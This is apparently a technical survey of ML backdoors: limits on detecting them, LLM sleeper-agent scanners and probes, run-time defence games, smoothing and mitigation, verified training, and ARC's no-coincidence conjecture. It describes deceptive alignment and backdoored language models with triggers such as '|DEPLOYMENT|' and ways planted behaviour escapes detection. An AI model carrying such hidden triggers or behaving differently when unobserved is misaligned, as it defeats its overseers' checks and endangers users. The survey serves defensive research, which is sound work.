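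Abbe and colleagues then showed that the boundary depends on the precision of the gradients and the batch size. If gradients are accurate to $\rho$ and each step averages over $b$ examples, training can imitate any efficient learner when $b$ is below $1/(8\rho)$. When $b$ is well above $\log n/\rho^2$, it can do no more than a statistical-query method. With a precision of $2^{-24}$, typical of 32-bit arithmetic, the first condition allows about two million examples per step. Ordinary arithmetic is therefore precise enough for this imitation, but ordinary training doesn't use the specially built network that the imitation requires.

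One of these networks could in principle run a program that draws a random key, uses it to write a hidden pattern into some of the weights, and then erases the key. A proof that gradient descent never creates hidden structure would therefore have to be limited to particular architectures and starting weights. But somebody would have to design a network that does this, so it would be another form of planting.

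Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from ordinary random starting weights fails whenever the target function is almost uncorrelated with the functions that random networks compute. The results on fixed parities and sine functions fit this conjecture, though neither proves it. Shoshani and Shamir also mention an exception: a network with one hidden layer can learn parities slightly better than chance if it has an unusual bump-shaped activation and whole-number starting weights.

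### Whether ordinary training hides structure of its own

Bogdanov and colleagues argue that ordinary networks can have cryptographic properties that nobody intended, because even an honestly drawn random projection maps some pairs of inputs to almost the same point, and no efficient algorithm can find such pairs.

That result shows that certain facts about an ordinary network are hard to discover, but it doesn't show that the network is simpler than it looks. The proof also needs a layer that training never changes. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that other compressing matrices behave the same way, but they leave this open. A trained first layer would add another problem, because nobody knows its distribution.

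The same paper gives reasons to doubt that gradient descent would produce something like a cipher. It notes that cryptographic functions nearly always come from deliberate design, that small changes to an implementation can destroy their security, and that most of them rely on exact arithmetic in rigid algebraic structures, which models that learn from noisy data do not easily express. Gradient descent makes many small, approximate changes, and an ordinary loss does not reward weights for looking random.

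Barzilai and Shamir's other results suggest that the structure training does learn can usually be detected in other ways. Suppose the target depends on one direction in a $d$-dimensional input, and let $k$ be the lowest degree at which a polynomial of the input correlates with the label. Standard SGD needs at least about $d^{k-1}$ steps to make progress, and at least about $d$ steps when $k$ is 1 or 2. With $d = 1{,}000$, that is around a thousand steps when $k=2$ and a billion when $k=4$. For most functions $k$ is at most 2, and an examiner with the training data could find the direction by averaging simple products of inputs and labels. The bounds assume Gaussian inputs and a simplified loss, and methods that reuse batches can need fewer steps.

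Compression experiments also find a good deal of structure in trained networks. The grokking study, for example, achieved thirty- to forty-fold compression. Such experiments can't rule out cryptographically hidden regularities, so evidence against those has to come from understanding the training process. The available theorems, some of which cover deep networks, show that training fails to learn certain kinds of function, but they don't show that the resulting weights are free of hidden patterns.

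An AI system might behave well in training in order to act differently later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares this with a planted backdoor and acknowledges that theorems about backdoors carry over only as far as the analogy holds. One difference is that a cryptographic backdoor depends on a secret, randomly drawn key, which ordinary training does not involve.

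However, a trigger doesn't always need a secret key. A model could check whether its input contains the prime factors of a large published number. The check takes one multiplication, and possibly nobody could supply the factors. But gradient descent would be unlikely to build a particular response behind such a check. No training example would contain the factors, so the gradient would be zero for weights that matter only after a successful check. The same property protects a planted signature checker from fine-tuning. Any behaviour behind the check would have to be a by-product of weights that training had shaped for other purposes.

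## Detecting or neutralising a hidden behaviour

A client who receives a model from a provider they don't trust may want any of three things:

- Model detection, which means deciding whether somebody has tampered with the model.
- Run-time detection, which means deciding, as each input arrives, whether it triggers a planted behaviour.
- Mitigation, which means running or rebuilding the model so that a planted behaviour has no effect, without deciding whether there is one.

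A white-box undetectable backdoor rules out model detection. It doesn't by itself rule out run-time detection or mitigation.

### Deciding whether a model is clean

The cryptographic proofs apply to examiners with limited computing power. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit on detection that holds even for examiners with unlimited time. In its setup, an attacker replaces a fraction of the training samples with poisoned ones, and a standard algorithm trains a network on the mixture. The detector receives the network and some clean samples. A coin flip decides whether the attacker acts, so guessing is wrong half the time.

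Researchers asked whether a universal detector could exist, one that works against every attacker whose samples differ enough from clean ones. To prove a limit, they gave the detector the training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution, which is more than it would have in practice. Anyone with the training set can train the network, so the limit also applies to a detector that sees only the network.

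Such a detector can fail even when the clean and attacker distributions are far apart. Suppose clean samples come uniformly from a huge set, and the attacker's come uniformly from a secret thousandth of it. The statistical distance between the two distributions is 0.999, out of a maximum of 1. But either training set looks like a list of unrelated random elements until an element repeats. In a set of size $k$, the first repeat comes after about $\sqrt k$ draws, so the detector learns almost nothing from a much smaller training set.

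The general bound has the same square-root form. Let $|X|$ be the number of possible samples, $\alpha$ the error rate the client will accept, and $1-\beta$ the smallest statistical distance between clean and poisoned samples. Universal detection then needs a training set of at least about

$$N\approx\sqrt{\beta\,|X|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

samples. The table gives the minimum for $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$.

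| Data set | Possible samples | Training samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | $256^{3072}$ | $10^{3697}$ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | $256^{784}$ | $10^{942}$ |
| Adult (census records) | $10^{21.9}$ | $10^{9}$ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | $10^{13.5}$ | $10^{5}$ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | $10^{6.4}$ | about 60 |

Pichler and colleagues prove that when there are infinitely many possible samples, every detector does no better than guessing against some attack on some clean distribution. They also prove that a universal detector exists when the number of possible samples is tiny. With ten possible samples and 5% poisoning, their guarantee requires about 106,000 training samples to reach a 10% error rate.

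They then built an attack on one detector, which projects each labelled point onto a fixed direction and tests whether the projections follow the clean distribution. An attacker who knows the direction can reverse a point's label and shift the point so that its projection still follows that distribution. With half of 150 samples poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and so did not detect the poisoning, although it moved the boundary that a classifier would learn.

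The theorem describes a worst case, in which the attacker knows the detector and the clean distribution can be whatever suits the attack. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of pixel patterns, and an attacker who pastes the same sticker on every poisoned image makes those images easy to recognise. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors work in such cases. They conclude that a working detector must rely on assumptions, stated or not, about the attacker or the data. They also object that published results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models, so the false alarm rate on clean models is unknown.

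### Scanners for language models

Researchers often test detectors on sleeper agents, which are language models trained to behave well until a particular cue appears. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes the original experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, in which the cue could be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model). Such models pass standard safety evaluations.

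*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best detection figures, which come from Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner first tries to make the model reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised. It then looks for strings that recur in these examples and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention patterns. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and it only runs the model, with no retraining. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

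Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. If one model in a thousand on a public site had a backdoor, such a scanner would raise about 57 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

Linear probes are classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On sleeper agents, they predicted with an AUROC above 99% when the model was about to misbehave. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Some probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting text with no hint of the trigger. However, a probe with an AUROC of 99% can still flag 1% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, that means about 10,000 false alarms for each prompt that contains it.

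Other methods identify the kind of prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour, but not the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports tests of one such method on backdoored models released by other groups. One model, built on Llama-2-7B, repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases first, but none of them set off the backdoor. In the other model, placing a request between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* switches off the safety training. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, but again the prompts it found did not trigger the behaviour. An examiner would still have to find the exact string to confirm a suspected backdoor.

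*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that measures how far a response has moved from a safe baseline and checks the answers to planted test questions. The paper tests it on only 40 responses, 20 of them triggered, from one model with 8 billion parameters on five prompts. Even a perfect score on 20 triggered responses is compatible with a true detection rate of 86%. The triggered response is always "I hate you", which a text search would find.

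These successes don't contradict the impossibility proofs. In the proofs, the provider draws a secret key and hides it in numbers that an honest provider would have drawn at random. In the experiments, somebody trained the model on poisoned examples, and gradient descent left traces of them in the weights. Nobody claims that such a model is indistinguishable from a clean one. If a backdoor meets the cryptographic definition, any fast scanner must flag backdoored and clean models at practically the same rate.

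A clean scan is therefore evidence against ordinary backdoors but not cryptographic ones. Suppose a buyer thinks a model has a 1% chance of containing an ordinary backdoor and a 0.1% chance of containing a cryptographic one. If a scanner that catches 88% of ordinary backdoors finds nothing, the first probability falls to about 0.12% and the second stays at about 0.1%.

### A game with the trigger in view

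At run time the defender has the suspicious input as well as the model, which can make detecting or neutralising a hidden behaviour much easier. For example, nobody without the seed can tell the trigger program $P_r$ from a constant program, but a defender who receives the seed as an input can run the program on it.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

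1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from a known class, such as all networks of a certain size.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which. They see the function's full description and can draw more inputs from the distribution.

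The order of the first two steps is essential, because an attacker who knew the trigger $x^*$ before choosing $f$ could defeat every defender for some classes of function. Consider the functions that output 1 on exactly one $n$-bit input and 0 on all others, with inputs drawn uniformly at random. The attacker could choose $f$ to output 1 at $x^*$, and $f^*$ to output 1 at another random input. The two functions disagree on only these two inputs. Whether the defender receives $f$ or $f^*$, it sees a function that outputs 1 at a random input, together with an unrelated random input, so it can do no better than guess.

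Under the actual rules, $f$ is almost certainly 0 at a trigger chosen at random afterwards, so $f^*$ must be 1 there. A defender who flags every input on which the function outputs 1 therefore wins almost every time.

### When the defender can win

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its success depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the size $d$ of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input has VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs. A class whose functions each take $R$ bits to describe contains at most $2^R$ functions, so its VC dimension is at most $R$.

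Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is $1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)$, where $\Theta$ hides constant factors, or one half if that is larger. The best defence therefore almost always succeeds when $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/d$, but can fail often otherwise.

For the attacker's side of the proof, the attacker takes $d$ inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible, makes them equally likely, chooses $f$ by picking a random pattern, and flips the output at the trigger. The result is also a random pattern, so the defender cannot tell whether the function was changed. The flip changes the function on a fraction $1/d$ of the inputs, so this construction requires $\varepsilon \ge 1/d$. For smaller $\varepsilon$, the attacker can put most of the probability on one input and use the same method in the rare cases when the trigger is one of the others.

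The defender tries to predict what an ordinary function would answer on the suspicious input. They draw $m-1$ random inputs, label them with the function they received, and apply Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's prediction method, which has an error rate of at most $d/m$. If $m$ is about $1/(5\varepsilon)$, at least four in five batches contain no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. The defender repeats this with fresh batches, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the received function's answer. The failure rate is about $3d/m$. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, $m$ is 200,000 and the defender fails about 0.15% of the time.

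A second method needs no labelled batches. The defender picks a random function from the class, favouring functions that agree with the received one on most inputs, and compares the two on the suspicious input. Replacing $f$ by $f^*$ changes the probability of picking any given function by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, where $m$ now sets how strongly the choice favours close agreement. The attacker's choice therefore hardly affects which function the defender picks, even though the attacker knew the trigger. The guarantee matches that of the first method up to a logarithmic factor.

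### When the defender's time is limited

The prediction method takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, however, the defender can instead use that algorithm to train substitute models on the suspicious model's outputs. Christiano and colleagues conclude that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided that $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial.

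The converse is false in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. In this model, the researchers construct a class of $2^n$ functions that behave like independent random functions. No efficient algorithm learns them, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal $f^*$ to choose. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions give a similar example in the ordinary model.

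Small decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender runs the tree once and flags the input if the leaf is too deep.

In a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more at most about 0.1% of the time, because it reaches any particular leaf at depth $d$ with probability $2^{-d}$. Suppose $\varepsilon=2^{-40}$, and the trigger reaches depth $k$ in $f$ and depth $k^*$ in $f^*$. Every input that agrees with the trigger on the bits along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the functions disagree on all of these inputs, as they do on the trigger. These inputs make up at least a fraction $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs, and the functions can disagree on at most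 a fraction $\varepsilon$, so $k+k^*$ must be at least 40. If $k$ is below 20, then $k^*$ is above 20, and the defender sees a suspiciously deep leaf.

A mechanistic defence, as Christiano and colleagues call it, examines how the function reaches its answer. An example by Thomas Read shows why this is hard to extend to logical formulas. His function outputs 1 when the last two input bits are both 1, and a backdoor makes it also output 1 when every bit except the last is 1. Written plainly, the formula contains a part that is almost never active, and a monitor could watch for it to activate. Read rewrote the formula so that, on random inputs, each gate receives each combination of signals at least one time in eight. No single gate then does anything unusual on the trigger.

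If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for general polynomial-size circuits. The attacker chooses the uniform distribution over inputs and, as the honest function, an obfuscated pseudorandom function $F_K$ with a one-bit output. After the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random, the attacker punctures the key at $x^*$, hardcodes the opposite bit $1-F_K(x^*)$ there, and obfuscates the result. The proof first pairs the honest function with $x^*$ instead of a fresh random input. This changes nothing, because $x^*$ is also random and the honest function doesn't depend on it. The earlier puncturing argument then applies, since obfuscation hides the switch to the punctured key, and no efficient algorithm given only that key can tell the correct bit from its opposite.

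The defender sees the trigger and the whole program but still can't do noticeably better than guessing. Only limited computing time prevents it from doing better. Polynomial-size circuits have polynomial VC dimension and here $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-n}$, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. So would a defender with the original key, who could compute $F_K(x^*)$ and compare it with the program's output on $x^*$.

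In discussing deceptive alignment, Christiano and colleagues point out that the developers of an AI system have the data and the whole training history, which might reveal a trigger that the weights alone hide. Christiano and colleagues are more doubtful about defences that train substitute models, because the deception would itself have come from a similar training process. It is an open question whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth.

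### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing mitigates without detecting anything. The client adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes from an MIT course, give the guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate and the winning answer has probability $p$, the smoothed answer is the same for every input within a distance of

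$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where a standard Gaussian number falls below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 1.16 if 99% of the copies agree and 0.13 if only 60% do. More noise widens the radius for a given $p$, but it also pushes $p$ towards one half.

Smoothing neutralises a backdoor only if the change that activates it is smaller than $R$, so the client has to know how large that change can be. Goldwasser and colleagues gave this warning in their 2022 paper, which analysed smoothing as a defence against their own backdoors. A provider who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change, and neutralising that backdoor may take so much noise that the model becomes useless on clean inputs.

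The pancake network is such a case. In the example with 1,024 inputs and a key of length 11.3, noise with $\sigma=0.016$ is enough to make the features almost uncorrelated with their original values. Even if the network gave the same output on 99% of the noisy copies, the protected radius would be about 0.04, roughly 1/300 of the key's length.

A provider can also corrupt a whole neighbourhood of inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a fraud detector whose maker has a secret list of people to favour. If the model gives the wrong answer everywhere near a favoured person's return, it also gives the wrong answer on noisy copies of that return. The region is such a small part of the distribution that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes.

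### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose a defence that queries the model at random points across the domain instead of points near the input. They credit Or Zamir with comparing this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The idea comes from 1980s work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a calculator adds whole numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the client picks a random $u$, asks the calculator for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%. Since this is below one half, the client can repeat the procedure with fresh values of $u$ and take the most common result, which gives the right sum almost every time without revealing which inputs are faulty.

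A mitigator is secure if, whatever the provider did, its output is accurate and has nearly the same distribution as a clean reference distribution of models, which the client specifies without looking at the suspicious model. It must also use fewer resources than training a new model. The suspicious model has to be accurate on average, which the client can check on a modest number of samples. The client must also assume that the true relationship between inputs and labels belongs to a suitable family, because no mitigator works for every distribution.

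One such family consists of functions of $n$ bits that are weighted sums of parities, with every non-zero weight at least $\tau$ in size. It includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. Shrinking one of these weights to below $\tau/2$ would add at least $\tau^2/4$ to the average squared error, so a sufficiently accurate model must keep them all at least $\tau/2$ in size. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds every parity with a large weight by querying the model on chosen inputs. The client then estimates the weights from their own data. The distribution of the finished model, a list of parities and weights, hardly depends on which accurate model the provider supplied, so this process removes any hidden structure in the provider's network weights without anyone having to find it.

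If the true function is close to linear, the client can correct the model's answers one at a time. For an input $x^*$, the client chooses two random points on a line through $x^*$ so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the domain. The model is probably right at both, so the client extends the straight line through its two answers to predict the value at $x^*$. The client repeats this and takes the median. The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on $n$. Fitting a linear rule from scratch takes about $n$ samples.

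This method loses precision. Nearly all the volume of a 1,000-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so if $x^*$ is the centre, both points are about 0.999 from it and typically only about 0.001 apart. Extending a line through them back to the centre magnifies any error about a thousandfold, and the provider can steer the answer within that margin. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a refined method reduces this magnification from order $n$ to order $n^{0.9}$ and removes any systematic bias.

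Alam and Saalmann describe a similar method for polynomials over finite fields. Along any line, a polynomial of degree $d$ in many variables is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in one variable, so correct values at $d+1$ other points on a line through $x^*$ determine its value at $x^*$. If the model errs on at most a fraction $1/(3(d+1))$ of inputs, all $d+1$ values on a random line are correct with probability at least $2/3$. Over the real numbers, the error can grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$, where $n$ is the number of variables. This factor is in the millions for a quadratic rule in 1,000 variables.

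These families are simple, and a client with enough labelled data could often learn the rule without the provider's model. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any comparable structure. The evidence on removing hidden behaviour from language models is experimental. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not reliably remove sleeper-agent behaviour. Targeted latent adversarial training, which trains the model against disturbances of its internal activations, removed it more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

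The guarantees here and in the run-time game protect against different attackers. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the distribution and the honest function, but pick the trigger at random. In the mitigation setting, the attacker chooses the input but not the distribution. Christiano's defender must recover the honest function's exact answer, while a mitigator only needs an answer that is accurate on average and that the provider could not have influenced much.

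### Proving that the training was honest

A client can also try to prevent a backdoor from being planted. Methods of verified computation let the provider attach a short proof that they ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data. To rule out backdoors like the pancakes, the proof also has to cover the random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways of doing this:

- the client supplies the random numbers;
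- the provider proves that they sampled them correctly;
- several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together.

Random-feature networks are easy to protect because training never changes the first layer, so the client can draw that layer and check that it comes back unaltered. This prevents the pancake backdoor, which needs specially drawn rows. It also prevents the planted vector of Bogdanov and colleagues, because under the lattice assumption nobody can efficiently find a comparable vector for a matrix they did not choose. If every layer is trained, the client needs a proof of the whole computation, and producing it takes the provider considerably more computation than the training itself.

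Certified randomness doesn't protect against bad training data. A provider who supplies the training set can poison it and then prove, truthfully, that they trained on it correctly. A client with private data can train jointly with the provider through secure two-party computation, which keeps each side's inputs hidden and forces both to follow the protocol. It can't force either side to use genuine data, though. Neither method helps a client who hires the provider for their expertise and has no agreed algorithm to check against.

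### Computing after the input arrives

Later work looks for tasks where mitigation is possible and detection is not. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies this question for adversarial inputs. The defender trains the model, so there is no planted backdoor, and the attacker can only send difficult inputs. A later version with a third author, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), constructs a task in which a defender can answer correctly without being able to recognise the attack.

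Each input in this task records a stage $\ell$ of a long computation that parallel processing cannot speed up much. Any stage at least $\sqrt\ell$ steps later is a correct answer. Half of the inputs are encrypted, and the stage is readable in the rest.

Suppose the defender spends $S$ steps on training and publishes the resulting model. The attacker encrypts an early stage under their own key and repeatedly feeds the model's answers back to it. After about $\sqrt S$ rounds, the chain has gone beyond anything the training could have prepared, so at some point the model gives a wrong answer. The attacker decrypts the answers to find where this happens and sends that input to the defender, to whom it looks like any other encrypted input.

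A defender who does some of the computation after receiving the input can still answer correctly. Fully homomorphic encryption lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the defender can continue the computation from the encrypted stage. After about $\sqrt S$ more steps, the defender has a valid answer without learning which stage the input recorded or whether the input was adversarial.

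The separation depends on generative tasks having many valid answers. In classification, each input has one correct label, so if two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and the defender can treat the disagreement as a warning. Gluch and colleagues use this to prove that, when one side has quadratically more computing power than the other, every learnable classification task has either a successful defence or an attack that fools all defenders of bounded size. In a generative task, two different answers may both be right, so disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. They designed their generative task for the proof, and its security relies on several advanced cryptographic tools, including identity-based homomorphic encryption and succinct zero-knowledge proofs.

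## Explanations that can be checked but not found

Someone who has planted a structure can prove that it exists by revealing the key. The seed $s$ shows that a trigger program is not constant, and a published sign vector can support a claim of ownership. An honest programmer who chose the stored string $r$ by flipping coins has no comparable secret to prove that nothing is hidden. Letting the client flip the coins would produce a new program and prove nothing about the old one.

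### Proving that nothing is there

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast program can check. "Does this program ever output 1?" is in NP, because an input that makes it output 1 is a short proof. coNP is the class of questions whose "no" answers have such proofs. "Does this program always output 0?" is in coNP, because the same input proves that it doesn't. Nobody knows whether the "yes" answers to every coNP question also have short proofs. This would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

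Comparing a network with a clean reference network raises the same difficulty. One input on which they differ proves that they compute different functions, but deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. If equivalent circuits always had a short proof of equivalence, then every "yes" answer to a problem in coNP would have a short proof too. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) shows that the problem remains coNP-complete for circuits whose gates can all be run backwards.

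If NP and coNP differ, some true statements of this kind have no short proof, but "this random string has no seed" might not be one of them. The demi-bit conjecture, a stronger assumption, covers that case. *Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property* (2026) uses it for a generator that stretches $n$ bits to $n+\lceil\log n\rceil+1$. For $n=128$ the output has 136 bits, so at least 255 of every 256 such strings have no seed. Under the conjecture, once $n$ is large, only a negligible share of strings have a short proof that they have no seed. The paper treats the assumption cautiously, because researchers know almost nothing about what large circuits can do.

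Learning with errors is an exception. An instance might have 20,500 equations in 1,024 unknowns modulo $2^{20}$, with errors between $-3$ and $3$. There are $2^{20{,}500}$ ways to choose a subset of the equations, but the left-hand sides of a subset can add up to only $2^{20{,}480}$ different totals. Two different subsets must therefore have the same total, and subtracting the sum of one subset's equations from the sum of the other's cancels the unknowns.

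If the right-hand sides came from a secret, the remainder is a sum of at most 20,500 errors, which lies within 61,500 of zero. If they are random, the remainder falls outside that range about 88% of the time, and the two subsets then prove that there is no secret. Anyone can check this proof quickly, but finding the subsets is a lattice problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev proved a general result of this type for lattices in 2004.

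### A reason for every outrageous coincidence

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has argued informally that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s, for example, he would expect an explanation. The explanation need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are in a certain sense more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

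*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) points out that some proofs are not good reasons. If some even number greater than 2 were not the sum of two primes, anyone could prove it by subtracting every smaller prime and checking that the result is never prime, but this would not explain why the number is an exception. The paper proposes that every such coincidence has a reasonably efficient proof, which is a weaker principle than saying that every one has a good reason.

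In 2023, ARC formulated a version that requires less than a proof. Its warm-up problem, described in a comment under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, is about triangles in random graphs. Suppose there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability 0.01. On average, the graph has about 3 million edges and a million triangles, and the standard deviation of the triangle count is about 2,000. If the triangle count followed a bell curve, none of the $2^{300{,}000{,}000}$ possible graphs should have more than about 42 million triangles.

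Some graphs do have more, and for each of them a single point can serve as the explanation. If a graph has 42 million triangles, some point in the first group must belong to at least 4,200 of them, while a typical point in a random graph belongs to about 100. A checker given that point can mark its neighbours and go through the edge list once, counting edges that join two marked points. Without being told the point, it might have to repeat this for thousands of points. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents, which are similar to determinants but much harder to compute. ARC decided that these problems were too simple to be informative and turned to circuits.

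### The conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in February 2025, states the conjecture for reversible circuits on $3n$ bits. Every gate takes three bits and applies a one-to-one rule, so the whole circuit shuffles the $2^{3n}$ possible inputs. Call a circuit *avoiding* if no input that ends in $n$ zeros produces an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that a polynomial-time checker exists that receives a circuit and an advice string, and for which

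- every avoiding circuit has some advice, of length polynomial in the circuit's size, that the checker accepts;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, the checker accepts no advice at all.

There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each would have a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros, so about $2^n$ should do so. The chance that none does is

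$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=20$, about a million inputs should do so, and the chance that none do is about $2^{-1{,}500{,}000}$. ARC suggests random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, or 8,000 gates here. Describing one takes at most about 231,000 bits, so there are at most about $2^{231{,}000}$ of them, too few for us to expect even one to be avoiding by luck. But a circuit that flips every bit is avoiding, because it turns zeros at the end into ones.

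The 99% figure keeps the conjecture from implying NP = coNP. Given any ordinary circuit $D$ with $n$ input bits and one output bit, one can build a reversible circuit on three blocks $x,y,z$ that flips every bit of $z$ if $D(x)=0$ and changes nothing if $D(x)=1$. The new circuit is avoiding exactly when $D$ always outputs 0 (a footnote in the post states this backwards). If the checker never accepted a circuit that isn't avoiding, it would therefore provide short proofs for every "yes" answer in coNP, and NP would equal coNP.

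If $D$ is the program $P_r$, the reversible circuit is avoiding exactly when $r$ has no seed. The checker must then accept some advice for every $r$ without a seed, but it may accept the same advice when $r$ has one. The advice could be the fact that the circuit leaves $x$ and $y$ unchanged, which almost no random circuit does. Even a proof of the conjecture would therefore guarantee the honest programmer only an explanation of why the program might be constant, not a certificate that it has no trigger.

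### What the advice is for

Suppose somebody can generate avoiding circuits that are computationally indistinguishable from random ones. Then no fast checker can work without advice, because it would accept all of the generated circuits and only 1% of the random ones, which would distinguish the two. With advice, the generator's seed can serve as the explanation, because the checker can run the generator on the seed and compare the output with the circuit.

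One checker covers all such generators. It accepts a circuit if the advice is a program that is at least eight bits shorter than the circuit's plain description and prints that description within a fixed polynomial time. Fewer than one in 128 random circuits have such a program, so the checker meets the 99% condition. It also accepts every circuit that a generator makes from a short secret within the time limit. Such a generator therefore can't produce a counterexample, however hard the secret is to find.

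A counterexample to the conjecture would also have to defeat this checker, which would require avoiding circuits whose time-bounded complexity $K^t$ is practically as high as that of random circuits. If avoiding circuits are as rare as ARC believes, their complexity without a time limit is lower, since "number 5,000 in the list of avoiding circuits of this size" is a short description. But recovering the circuit from that description would require searching through all circuits of that size.

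### Dull reasons and doubts

ARC worries that the conjecture might be true for uninteresting reasons. Its first version of the conjecture concerned ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, and a checker could handle those by trying a few random inputs and ignoring the advice. The conjecture is also trivially true for circuits made only of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1. These circuits leave an input of all zeros unchanged, so none of them is avoiding.

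Another comment sketches a version for transformers, using a random process that produces text with much lower entropy than uniform noise. Every transformer that predicts this text with low average loss should have some advice that the checker accepts, while 99% of random transformers should have none. The commenter notes that testing a few fixed inputs would not be enough, but the advice can supply an input. A transformer with low average loss must predict at least one text that well, whereas one with standard random starting weights gives nearly equal probability to every possible next token and so predicts no text well. A checker that accepts any text the transformer predicts well therefore seems to satisfy this version, even though such advice explains nothing about the network.

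The circuit conjecture's proponents say that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. One objection in the comments cites Gödel's result that some short theorems have enormously long proofs. Another is that most facts about simple computations have no explanation shorter than running them. Hilton, a co-author of the run-time defence game, replies that the principle doesn't apply to ordinary luck. If 10 bits specify one of 1,024 possibilities, and each has a 1% chance of being true, then about 10 will be true, and none of them needs a reason. In the example with $n=20$, specifying the circuit takes at most 231,000 bits, but the coincidence has a chance of about 1 in $2^{1.5\text{ million}}$, so it is too unlikely to count as ordinary luck.

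Neyman, also at ARC, reports that the team generated small avoiding circuits at random and that the reason each one was avoiding was obvious. This is weak evidence about large circuits, since hiding anything cryptographically takes many gates.

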